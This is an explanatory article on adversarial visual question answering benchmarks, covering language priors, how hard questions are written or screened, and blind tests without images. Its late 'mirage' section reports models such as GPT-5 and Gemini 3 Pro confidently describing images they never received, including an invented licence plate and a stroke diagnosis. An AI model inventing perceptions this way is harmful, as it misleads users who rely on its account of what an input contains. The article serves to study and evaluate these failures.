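# Adversarial visual question answering: testing whether multimodal models see the image and read its text

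## What is an adversarial question about an image, and what does it test?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. For example, a system receives a street photograph and the question "How many bikes are there?", and has to return a short answer. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) defined the open-ended form of the task and published a dataset of about 205,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Paid online workers wrote three questions for each photograph, and ten other workers answered each question. An answer that *n* of the ten gave scores min(*n*/3, 1), so matching three people earns full marks.

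Today, such tests evaluate multimodal models, which accept images and text as input and answer in text. Most consist of a language model joined to an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into numbers the language model can use.

An adversarial question is a valid, answerable question that someone selected or wrote because models are likely to answer it wrongly. The idea goes back to the 2015 instructions for the VQA dataset, which told workers about a "smart robot" that understood images well and asked them to stump it with a question that any person could answer from the picture. Those workers had no model to try their questions on, so they had to imagine what would be hard. Later projects, beginning with *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021), let question writers try their questions on a real model.

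### Two bananas

A model asked "What colour is the banana?" can answer "yellow" without receiving the photograph and will usually be right. Agrawal and colleagues used this example to explain why programs that read only the question scored surprisingly well on their dataset. A model's language prior is the answer it would favour based only on the question's wording and general knowledge.

When the photograph shows a yellow banana, a model can name the color correctly from its prior alone, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it used the picture. A photograph of an unripe, green banana does test this, because a model that relies on its prior will still answer "yellow" instead of "green".

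Priors of this kind were common throughout the 2015 dataset. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". A program that always answered "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" would score 87% on them. Part of the cause was that people wrote the questions while looking at the picture, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture without one.

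### From pixels to an answer

A model can also get the green banana question wrong because the relevant detail never reached the language model, which writes the answer. An image usually passes through an encoder and a projector first, a sequence that *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reading illegible text, calls the standard recipe.

Gemma 3, an open model from Google, is one example, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the numbers. The model takes in an image of 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes its content. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to produce a 16 × 16 grid. A projector converts these 256 vectors into "visual tokens", which have the same format that the language model uses for words. The language model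 receives them with the question and generates its answer one token at a time.

An image can lose detail at several points, starting with resizing. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, shrinks every picture to 336 × 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). A full page of print is unlikely to stay legible at that size. Newer models accept much larger images but still have limits. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude 4.7 and later models reduce a 3840 × 2160 screenshot to 2576 × 1449 pixels, and other Claude models reduce it to 1456 × 819. A letter 20 pixels high in the original would then be about 13 pixels high at the larger size and under 8 at the smaller. The guide warns that resizing can make text less legible.

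The model then merges patches. In Gemma 3, each visual token stands for a square 56 pixels wide, which can hold several letters of small print. Finer patches keep more detail but give the language model more tokens to process, and Google lets its customers choose the balance. Google's guide *Media resolution* lists a default of 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and 4, with settings from 280 to 2,240, and recommends the higher settings for reading charts and dense documents. For ordinary PDF pages, however, Google finds that quality typically levels off at 560 tokens. Qwen3-VL, an open model family from China, compresses each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one token. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how it also feeds in vectors from three different depths of the encoder to preserve both fine and coarse information.

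The projector can also damage image information. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) found that 40–60% of the nearest-neighbour ranking among images changed after this step. That doesn't necessarily mean content was lost. However, the study also tried to reconstruct the original patch vectors from the projected ones, and the patches it reconstructed poorly helped explain wrong answers to questions about fine details.

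Some models feed image patches to the language model without a separate encoder, and Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, expect these designs to catch up with those that have one as training grows. In either design, the language model may rely on what it learned from text even when the visual tokens contain the answer.

### Grounding and localisation

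Researchers use "grounding" in two senses. In the broad sense, visual grounding means basing an answer on what the image shows. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) used it this way in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, where they wanted models to answer for the "right reasons". The narrower sense is localisation, marking where an object lies, which object-detection tests have long measured by overlap. In the PASCAL VOC challenge, a predicted box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*).

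A model can answer a question correctly but locate the evidence wrongly, or the reverse. In one case from *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a model had to count the mobile-phone stations in a table that met certain conditions. It correctly answered 3 but pointed to the wrong place as its evidence. A model might also draw an accurate box around the green banana and call it yellow. A VQA score is therefore at best evidence about grounding in the broad sense. Benchmark labels also need some care, since the category that *HumanSightBench* calls "Grounding" consists mostly of counting questions.

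### Early attempts to defeat the prior

The first large remedy was VQA v2, a dataset built by Goyal and colleagues. For each existing question, they showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new people then answered the question for the chosen picture. This produced pairs of similar images with the same question but different answers, so a program that ignores the image must get at least one of each pair wrong. Balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not have achieved this, because the opening words of a question already reveal so much about its answer. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition, trained on the old data, scored 60.4% on the old questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones.

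Workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, often because exceptions to the usual answer were too rare. For example, they could not find a picture of a banana that was not yellow. The questions with the strongest priors were therefore among the hardest to balance.

VQA-CP, short for "changing priors", kept the images unchanged but redistributed the questions between training and test. Agrawal and colleagues grouped questions that shared both their opening words and their answer, then put each group entirely in either the training data or the test. In one version, "white" and "red" were common answers to "What color" questions in training, while "black" was the most frequent in the test. A model that relied on the common training answers would therefore tend to get the test questions wrong. The same competition winner scored 59.7% on VQA v2 and 36.3% when Agrawal and colleagues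 retrained and tested it on the re-sorted version. Two other models changed places in the ranking, so the old ranking of their designs had also been wrong.

VQA-CP requires control over the training data, which outside testers of current commercial models do not have. Editing images avoids that problem and can also supply examples that are rare in ordinary photos, such as oddly coloured bananas. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) made counterfactual images, which show familiar things with unexpected features, such as a blue strawberry on a plain background. Three fairly small models answered questions like "What color is this strawberry?" correctly more than 80% of the time, and most of their errors confused similar colours, such as gold and orange. Even small models therefore now mostly pass the plain banana test. To catch a current model, a question usually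 has to make the conflict between image and expectation harder to see.

### Why pixel noise is a different test

In much of machine learning, an "adversarial example" is instead an image to which an attacker has added noise that is too faint for people to notice but calculated to change a model's output. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) found that such attacks disturbed 66.4% of the responses collected from four open multimodal models.

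An adversarial question about an image tests whether a model can get the answer from a picture that people can inspect, usually an unaltered photograph or document. A photograph of a strawberry edited to look blue also counts, because everyone can see the edit and it changes the right answer. Adding noise to an image instead tests whether a model's output is stable under a change that should not matter, since people still see the same picture and the right answer stays the same.

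A model trained to resist calculated perturbations can still do poorly on adversarial questions written by people. Sheng and colleagues tested one such model, VILLA, on human-written questions. Its larger version scored 25.8%, slightly below the 26.9% scored by the larger version of UNITER, which had no such training.

### Scenes, text and charts

Adversarial questions fall into three families by the kind of image, and each tests a distinct ability.

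Scenes are photographs or drawings of objects, people and places. To answer questions about a scene, a model has to recognise things and their properties, count them, and work out where they are relative to one another.

Text-heavy images, such as signs, labels and comic pages, test optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of text in an image into characters by either a separate program or the multimodal model itself. The language prior affects how models read spelling as well as how they see colour. Su and colleagues asked four models to copy the text in a jagged speech bubble that read "cirto". All four answered "Grito" in each of three attempts. "Grito" is Spanish for "shout", the word one would expect in such a bubble.

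Charts and documents also contain text, but a model must do more than read it. It must connect a bar with its label and the scale on the axis, or a number in a table with its row and column. Otherwise, it can transcribe every number correctly and still report the wrong year's sales.

Scores suggest that these abilities are separate. Su and colleagues report pass@3, the share of items (an image, a question and its reference answer) that a model answers correctly in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max on charts, 78.7% to 67.4%, but scored lower on OCR, 58.0% to 62.7%. On counting, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of the eight models, at only 27.5%. The comparison is slightly rough because Qwen-3.8-Max received resized images and GPT-6 Astra did not. The scores also don't show that charts are easier than text in daily use, because the benchmark's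 makers had removed items that models found easy.

Chen and colleagues arrived at a similar division by studying training. They projected that models without an image encoder would match those with one early on charts, but much later on OCR and the description of natural images. In their explanation, a chart can often be reduced to symbols, after which the task depends mostly on language and reasoning. OCR requires detailed perception of characters and their positions, and natural images require a rich visual vocabulary.

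### When a failure means something

A wrong answer is informative only if people can answer the question and need the image to do so. Sheng and colleagues state these conditions by requiring the image to be "necessary and sufficient". An image is unnecessary for answering "What is the capital of USA?", and it is insufficient for answering "What is the person doing?" if it shows several people doing different things. A wrong answer to the second question is then the fault of the question, because it doesn't specify which person is meant.

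Neither condition is guaranteed, even when question writers try to meet it. In 2015, Agrawal and colleagues told their workers to ask only questions that required the image, but people who never saw the images still answered 40.8% correctly, compared with 83.3% for people who did. Su and colleagues therefore kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly and it could not be answered without its image.

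Passing both checks shows that there was something to see and that people saw it, but not why the model missed it. The model may have misread the task, reasoned badly from a correct perception, or given a right answer that the scoring program rejected. The human comparison also has a weakness. Su and colleagues let their annotators zoom into the original image, while three of the eight models worked from a resized copy, where some of the small print that people read may have been illegible.

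## How are questions that fool models made?

Projects that set out to fool models use them at different stages. Some let writers try their questions on a model as they work, some use a model to choose or describe the images, and some use several models to sort finished questions. Each method has its own drawbacks and biases the finished test in its own way. All the methods below leave the images unchanged. Editing images, as with the blue strawberry, is a separate technique.

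### Writing against a live model

In 2021, Sheng and colleagues built AdVQA, the dataset behind the human-written questions mentioned above, in three stages. In the first, a paid online worker saw a photograph of an everyday scene and typed a question about it. MoViE+MCAN, the model that had won the 2020 VQA competition, answered immediately. If the answer was right, the worker tried another question. The task ended when the worker reported a wrong answer or had tried at least ten questions. The worker could also skip a photograph after three failed attempts to fool the model.

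A worker could therefore finish early by calling a right answer wrong. To catch this, in the second stage two other people looked at the image, the question and the model's answer, and judged whether the answer was wrong and the question was valid. A third person settled disagreements. Workers received a bonus only for questions that passed. In the last stage, ten people answered each remaining question and could mark it as unanswerable.

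Workers submitted 75,669 questions and claimed that 33,074 of them had fooled the model. Validators confirmed 28,522 of these claims and rejected the rest, about one in seven. A confirmed question took an average of about five tries and four minutes. Many of these questions look ordinary. For example, three models correctly counted two cats in one photograph, but when asked for the brand of the LG television in the same picture, they answered Sony, Samsung and Samsung.

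People scored 91.18% on the AdVQA test questions, and the model in the loop scored 10.33%. The model's score is a poor measure of its general ability because the test includes only questions it got wrong. The score is above zero mainly because the ten people who answered each question sometimes disagreed, and matching just one of them still earns partial credit. On a subset of questions where all ten agreed, the model scored about 0.1%.

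A more useful figure is the 26.64% scored by a retrained version of that model. Sheng and colleagues kept the architecture but changed the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. The 16-point difference suggests that some of the difficulty was specific to the original model's weights. They offer two explanations. The workers may have adapted to the quirks of the model they were trying to fool, or the retrained model may have had an advantage in how it was selected. The researchers used AdVQA's own validation questions to choose the best saved version of every model except the original, which had helped to create those questions. Either way, most of the difficulty carried over to other models. The retrained model scored 71.36% on the older VQA v2 dataset, and no other model in the main comparison scored above 34% on AdVQA.

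This method typically biases a dataset toward the kinds of questions that fool the model, because writers keep returning to them. In AdVQA's test set, 41.9% of the answers are numbers, compared with 12.3% in VQA v2, because the models of 2021 were bad at counting. They were also bad at reading, and an OCR program's output alone contained the answer to 15.4% of the validation questions. A model built to read text in images scored highest, at 33.5%. AdVQA therefore reflects the weaknesses of models from 2021, and much of it would be easier for a model that has since learned to count and read.

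Question writers can also create a new language prior while defeating the old one. Always answering "no" gets 62.3% of AdVQA's yes/no questions right, while VisualBERT, one of the better models tested, got 55.5%. Probably the model the writers were trying to fool said "yes" too readily, and they learned to ask questions whose correct answer was "no".

### What happens when the model is retrained

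In the same year, *Adversarial VQA*, by Li, Lei and colleagues, described a parallel dataset, AVQA, with two changes to the procedure. They picked one of three models at random to test each question, so that writers could not tune their questions to a single model. They also collected questions in three rounds and retrained the models between rounds on everything gathered so far. They took images from new sources, including films and pictures posted online, because the models had already trained on the usual collection.

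Writers produced 243,000 questions about 37,900 images, and about 177,000 of the questions remained in the released dataset. The roughly 35,000 questions for validation and testing had all fooled a model, but the training set also includes questions that the models got right. Each image took 1.6 tries on average, and each confirmed question took about a minute. This looks like far less work than AdVQA required, but writers had to stop after five tries, which lowers the average, and the unfamiliar pictures may also have made the models easier to fool.

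The share of questions confirmed as model errors rose from 35.2% to 49.0% in the second round, even though the models had been retrained. It fell to 34.4% in the third, when Li and colleagues added the film frames, which were easier for the models. The number of tries hardly changed. In samples of 300 questions per round, the share of counting questions rose from 23.3% to 35.3%, and the share about how objects relate to each other rose from 8.3% to 28.3%. Li and colleagues suspect that the writers learned the models' weaknesses faster than retraining corrected them. Training on all three rounds raised the score of the smaller version of UNITER only from 18.8% to 24.1% on the AVQA test, where Li and colleagues estimate human performance at about 78%.

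AVQA's questions also seem less tied to the models used to collect them. BUTD, an older design that played no part in the collection, scored 19.7% on the test, in the same range as the three targeted models (18.8% to 20.6%). These scores show nothing like the large gap between AdVQA's original model and its twin. That fits with AVQA's random choice of opponent, but the models tested differed too little in design for the result to be conclusive.

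Programs can also reword existing questions automatically, which avoids paying writers. Li and colleagues tried three. TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, needed 39.5 attempts on average and made the model fail 1.4% of the time, against 38.1% for the human writers. Another program succeeded 88.6% of the time, but it worked only on questions of more than ten words, which excluded about 95% of the questions. Rewording can also change the right answer without anyone noticing. "Window" and "skylight" are near-synonyms in a thesaurus, but in a photograph of a room they may be different things.

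### Finding pairs of photographs that a model mixes up

*NaturalBench* (2024) searches for pictures rather than questions. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. If two photographs, *i₀* and *i₁*, have captions *t₀* and *t₁*, and *S*(*i*, *t*) is the score for an image and a caption, CLIP matches them correctly when *S*(*i₀*, *t₀*) and *S*(*i₁*, *t₁*) are both higher than the two crossed scores, *S*(*i₀*, *t₁*) and *S*(*i₁*, *t₀*). If either true pairing scores lower than a crossed one, CLIP has confused the two photographs, which usually means they show similar things.

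The benchmark's makers searched a collection of captioned photographs for pairs that confused both CLIP and a second image-caption matching model, BLIP-2. They kept about 2,000 pairs, and annotators discarded some 800 in which one caption fitted both pictures. ChatGPT then wrote two questions for each remaining pair from the captions alone. The answer to one question had to be "yes" for the first picture and "no" for the second, and the answers to the other had to be the reverse. Some questions were multiple-choice, with two options, and the correct option switched between the pictures in the same way.

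ChatGPT wrote the questions without seeing the pictures, so it could easily get an answer wrong. For one pair, it asked whether the motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform, and the answer was yes in both photographs. Two people therefore answered every question, with "unanswerable" as a third choice, and the researchers kept an item only if both agreed on the correct answer. Otherwise ChatGPT tried again, up to three times.

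Applying the same procedure to other captioned collections brought the total to 10,000 items, with 7,600 in English and 2,400 in Chinese and Hindi. The full set took about 500 hours of paid work at $14 an hour, or roughly $7,000. That is about three minutes per item, including the checks, whereas AdVQA's writers took four minutes per question, not counting the time to validate and answer it.

Each group has two images and two questions, which make four image-question pairs. Group accuracy is the share of groups in which a model gets all four right. Guessing yields 6.3%. The third column below shows the group accuracy expected if the four answers were independent, which is the single-answer accuracy raised to the fourth power.

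| | Single answers | Expected if independent | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.0% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.9% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 44.3% | 39.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9% | 22.5% | 14.8% |

The fall in o3's accuracy from 86.1% on single answers to 55.1% on whole groups is about what arithmetic predicts for a model that gets one answer in seven wrong. LLaVA-1.5 does worse on groups than its single-answer accuracy predicts. *NaturalBench* attributes this to the model's tendency to give the same answer to a question whichever picture comes with it, which guarantees a failed group.

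GPT-4o also favours one answer to some extent. When the test's makers shifted its decision threshold so that it had to give each answer twice within a group, its group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. Evidently it often rated the right combination of answers highest but leaned towards one answer without this constraint. The constraint makes the task easier, though, because it uses information about how the test is built.

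Much of the difficulty comes from how the photographs are paired. GPT-4o scored 72.5% on questions about randomly paired photographs, but only 38.3% on questions written in the same way about confusable pairs from the same collection. A random pair might show a dog and a kitchen, which a model can tell apart by almost any detail.

The o3 and Gemini scores date from 2025, several model generations ago, so 55.1% doesn't measure what the best models can do now. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) includes it in a study of whether models' answers are logically consistent with each other.

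*NaturalBench* does not select questions to fool a particular question-answering model, so it avoids the problem of the twin. But the matchers still affect which images it contains. Many of the open models in its results table use CLIP as their image encoder, and pictures that CLIP encodes similarly may be unusually hard for them. ChatGPT also relies on captions to write the questions, so it cannot ask about the small print on a poster if no caption mentions it.

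### Questions written from a model's mistakes

People can also base questions on the mistakes a model makes when it describes an image. Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić did this for the "trick" questions in *DARE* (2025), a multiple-choice benchmark with five kinds of question. They picked photographs by hand and had GPT-4 and Gemini each describe half of them. Annotators checked the descriptions against the photographs and wrote questions aimed at the mistakes. For example, if a description put a cup on the wrong side of a plate, the annotator could ask where the cup was.

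For each question, the annotator wrote four correct and four incorrect answers. The researchers drew on these to make sets of four options with one right answer. Two other people judged every option separately, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. The work paid $12 an hour and yielded 232 validation and 229 test questions of this kind. AdVQA has many more questions, but annotators who start from a known error don't have to find one by trial and error.

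People answered 92% of a sample of the trick questions correctly. Gemini Flash scored 70.0%, Idefics2 59.5%, GPT-4 53.7% and LLaVA 1.6 51.7%, where guessing would give 25%. Sterz and colleagues note that the questions target errors in descriptions by GPT-4 and Gemini, so they are unsuitable for ranking those two models. The comparison with people is fairer for Idefics2 and LLaVA, which wrote none of the descriptions, and both still scored more than 30 points lower. Gemini's high score is surprising given this targeting, but a model that makes a mistake when describing an image freely may often be able to find the right answer once a question directs it to the relevant spot.

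The 70% is also rather fragile. When Sterz and colleagues asked Gemini each question with three different sets of options and counted it as correct only if all three answers were right, the score fell to 38.8%.

This method can only target errors that appear in a model's description. If the description leaves out the background, it gives annotators no errors about the background to turn into questions, even if the model would fail a direct question about it.

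### Rewriting questions on existing datasets

Adversarial questions can be made by rewriting questions from public datasets, which avoids the need to collect new images. *FVQA 2.0* (2023) did this for questions that require outside facts as well as an image. One system answered 87.5% of the original questions correctly and 76.9% of the adversarial variants, so the rewriting did make them harder. The variants were still easier than the standard test set, where the same system scored 69.6%, because they were based on unusually easy questions. A score on rewritten questions is therefore hard to interpret without the score on the originals.

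*GroundVQA* is a larger and more recent example, with about 4,000 items. Its images come from the makers' own photographs and six public datasets:

- Visual Genome and GQA, for everyday scenes
- TextCaps and WearVQA, for text in photographs and pictures from wearable cameras
- DocVQA and ChartQA, for documents and charts

Its categories are OCR grounding, spatial reasoning, physical reasoning, adversarial hallucination, document understanding, chart reasoning and ambiguous visual evidence. Unlike the items described so far, many of these require the model to reject a false premise or say that the picture does not show enough. For example, a question might ask for the colour of a dog's collar when the dog has none. A model that always supplies an answer will fail such items however well it perceives images. One that refuses too readily might do well on them for the wrong reason, so the test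 also needs ordinary answerable questions to detect this.

The page that accompanies the *GroundVQA* dataset describes the items as "manually reviewed" and meant for evaluation, not training, but it omits most of what a reader would need to judge a score. It does not specify who reviewed the items, how many people had to agree, or what happened to disputed ones. It names no model that the questions fooled, so it is unclear whether "adversarial" describes a test that the items passed or just the intention behind them. It includes no example questions with answers, no rules for scoring a refusal, and no results for models or people. A formal citation is still to come and may include the missing details. For now, *GroundVQA* is useful as a set of test items, but it does not support claims about how hard those items are.

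Reused images can also be duplicates, since public datasets borrow from one another. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) drew 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and used perceptual hashes to remove near-duplicates. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The project also built a second test of 200 items, with images from six benchmarks, and checked that these did not overlap with the images from the first 21. These steps keep the two tests separate, but they cannot show that a commercial model has never trained on the pictures, many of which have been online for years, often with the original questions and answers beside them.

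### Generating questions in bulk and keeping the hard ones

In model screening, which HumanSightBench also used, the questions are written first, and models are then used to choose which ones to keep. *ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how the number of questions shrinks during screening.

Their benchmark tests whether a model can recognise the same building in different kinds of image, for example by choosing the photograph that belongs to a floor plan. They gathered 3.9 million images from property listings and architecture websites and recorded which ones showed the same building. Producing correct answers then took almost no work, because a program could match a floor plan with a photograph from the same listing. For the three wrong options, the program again used CLIP to choose the most similar-looking images of other buildings,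 because random options had made many questions too easy.

The program generated 2,200 candidates, 200 for each of 11 question types, and four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1) answered all of them. Keeping only the questions that at most two models got right left 1,013. Two researchers then checked these by hand for duplicate images, wrong image types and questions that no one could solve, and balanced the final set of 354 questions.

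| Screening models that were right | Candidates | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of four | 147 | 33 | 22% |
| One of four | 256 | 77 | 30% |
| Two of four | 610 | 244 | 40% |

The more models answered a question wrongly, the less likely it was to survive manual review. This would make sense if broken questions were more common among the hardest ones, though the balancing also affected which questions stayed. Without the review, a benchmark built by screening would partly reward models for matching wrong answer keys.

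Questions that were hard for the four screening models were also hard for models that had taken no part in the screening. Parikh and García del Castillo y López grouped the final questions by how many of the four had answered them correctly, then tested other models on each group. Those models averaged 28.7% on questions that all four had missed, 41.4% where one had been right and 59.0% where two had.

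The models did not always fail the same questions again. During screening, the four models gave 565 right answers to the 354 questions that were later kept. In the final evaluation, just three of them, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Pixtral Large, gave about 645. GPT-4.1 scored 78.0%, ranking fourth of 25 models. Some of the original misses must have been due to bad luck or to differences in how the models received the questions, and one screening attempt cannot distinguish these from real weaknesses.

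Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score on *ARCH-B*, 83.9%. People recruited online scored 35.4%, where guessing gives 25%. They had no training in architecture and received a flat payment for finishing, so some may not have tried hard. Still, *ARCH-B* shows that screening questions against models selects for hard questions, which aren't necessarily easy for people. Two researchers found every question solvable, but AdVQA provided a stronger guarantee that ordinary people could answer its questions, because its writers had to be able to answer their own from a photograph.

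### The methods compared

| Method | Example and size | Human work | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing with a model in the loop | AdVQA (Sheng and colleagues): 28,522 questions; AVQA (Li and colleagues): about 177,000, including training data | High: one to four minutes to write each question, then validation or answers from about ten people | Favours the known weak points of the models used, especially counting |
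| Mining confusable image pairs | *NaturalBench*: 10,000 items | Moderate: about 500 hours in all | Similar-looking scenes, and only details that captions mention |
| Writing from errors in descriptions | "Trick" questions (Sterz and colleagues): 461 | High per question: a writer and two or three checkers | Tied to the describing models and to what they chose to mention |
| Rewriting existing datasets | *GroundVQA*: about 4,000 items | Manual review, of unstated extent | Models may know the images; difficulty depends on the starting questions |
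| Generating and screening | ARCH-B (Parikh and García del Castillo y López): 354 of 2,200 candidates | Low for generation, then two reviewers for 1,013 questions | Collects broken items and chance failures; may be hard for people too |

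## Can models answer without seeing the image?

A question tests vision only if its text does not give away the answer, whichever method produced it. Researchers usually check this with a blind test, in which they ask the same questions without the images and count how many answers are still right. People scored 40.8% this way on the 2015 VQA dataset, and models now score higher on far harder material. Brown, Yang and colleagues found in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with pictures, without the pictures.

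A model tested without the image may score low because it declines to guess, even if the questions are full of clues. It may reply that it needs to see the picture, which testers usually count as a wrong answer. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.2% without images on multiple-choice questions where guessing gives 24.6%. The smallest of the 22 language models in that test scored highest, with 26.4%, probably because it refused least often.

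### Describing images that are not there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do when an image is missing and they aren't told. It introduces Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions that ask about an image but come without one. The set has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and birds to licence plates and circuit diagrams. The sensible reply is to ask for the picture. On average, the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, instead answered over 60% of the questions as if they could see an image.

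The answers could be very specific even though the models had received no image. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and diagnosed a stroke when asked about a brain scan. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues call such an invented image a mirage, to distinguish it from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model gets details wrong about an input it did receive.

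The rate depends on the set-up. GPT-5 judged the responses, and any response that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the mirage rate rose to 90–100% for most models. Models flagged the missing image more often on their public chat sites than through the programming interface, but this difference largely disappeared when the prompt began "Number of attachments: 1". Because that line is false, describing an image in response to it is a more excusable mistake than inventing one unprompted. The same thing can happen in practice when an upload fails but the software still reports an attachment.

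### How much of a score survives

When a model invents a picture, its benchmark score rises only if the resulting answer happens to be right. To see how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks. Three were medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine). The others were MMMU-Pro, a stricter version of MMMU, and two video tests, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The prompts without images were otherwise identical to the normal ones.

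The mirage score is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 47.9%, compared with 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is therefore 47.9 / 76.0 = 0.63. Across the six benchmarks, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without images, and the averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

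Lucky guesses inflate this ratio. With four options, random answers are right 25% of the time, so a fairer calculation subtracts 25 points from both scores: (47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) = 0.45. By that measure, GPT-5.1 kept less than half of its above-chance performance. The distortion is worse on VQA-RAD, where every question is yes/no. If a model scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them, its mirage score would still be about 0.71.

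The correction also affects the study's strongest claim, that blind accuracy exceeded the accuracy added by images in every pairing of a model and a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues report how many blind answers were correct for nine of these pairings, which is enough to check the claim. Chance accuracy is 25% on MMMU-Pro and 20% on the other two benchmarks, which have five options per question.

| Benchmark | Model | Blind | With images | Blind, above chance | Gain from images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
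|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 22.9 | 28.1 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 24.6 | 18.4 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 19.6 | 36.4 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 23.9 | 21.6 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 29.2 | 16.7 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 17.9 | 39.9 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
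| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 23.8 | 17.7 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 24.9 | 18.6 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 12.1 | 36.7 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Even without the correction, the claim fails for Gemini 3 Pro on both medical benchmarks, where adding images raised the model's score by more than its entire score without them. With the correction, the claim fails in four of the nine cases. All three models still beat chance by at least 12 points on questions that are supposed to require a picture, which is a weaker finding but a serious one.

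A further problem is that the mirage scores for MMMU-Pro may be too high, because the blind runs may have used an easier format than the runs with images. The three scores with images are identical to those Google DeepMind published when it launched Gemini 3. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines the benchmark's official score as the average of two settings, one with ten options and one in which the whole question appears inside a screenshot. Both are harder than the four-option version that Asadi and colleagues describe using. GPT-4o scored 64.7% with four options and averaged 51.9% on the official settings. Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that the leading models scored slightly above 88.6% with four options.

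### Where the blind answers come from

Some questions need only general knowledge. Yue and colleagues give the example of a cartoon in which a standing figure represents the Grange, a nineteenth-century American organisation. The accompanying question is which group supported the Grange most. Llama 3, a text-only model, identified the Grange as a farmers' organisation and chose "Western farmers".

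Models may also have trained on the test questions. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* estimates this "leakage" by comparing a multimodal model's score without images with the score of the language model it was built on. On MMMU, the open multimodal model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% without images and 44.8% with them. Its language model, Mixtral, scored 25.7%, 17.9 points lower than Sphinx-X-MoE without images. But Mixtral scored 35.1% when its prompt included two worked examples, so about half of that gap could come from practice at answering in the expected format.

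The wording of the prompt also affects how well models answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's normal blind answers with its answers when the prompt said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects, worse in five and the same in two. The researchers suspect that a model uses hidden patterns in a benchmark when it answers as if an image were present, but not when it is told to guess. That is possible, but the second prompt also asked for written reasons, which may have changed the answers. Either way, benchmark makers who look for text-answerable questions by asking models to guess will miss some.

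The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, to find such patterns. They gave it 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On a held-out test set, it outperformed the frontier multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have already memorised the questions.

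A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray. The larger models may not have used the same clues as the small one, however. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions of exactly this kind, an advantage the radiologists lacked.

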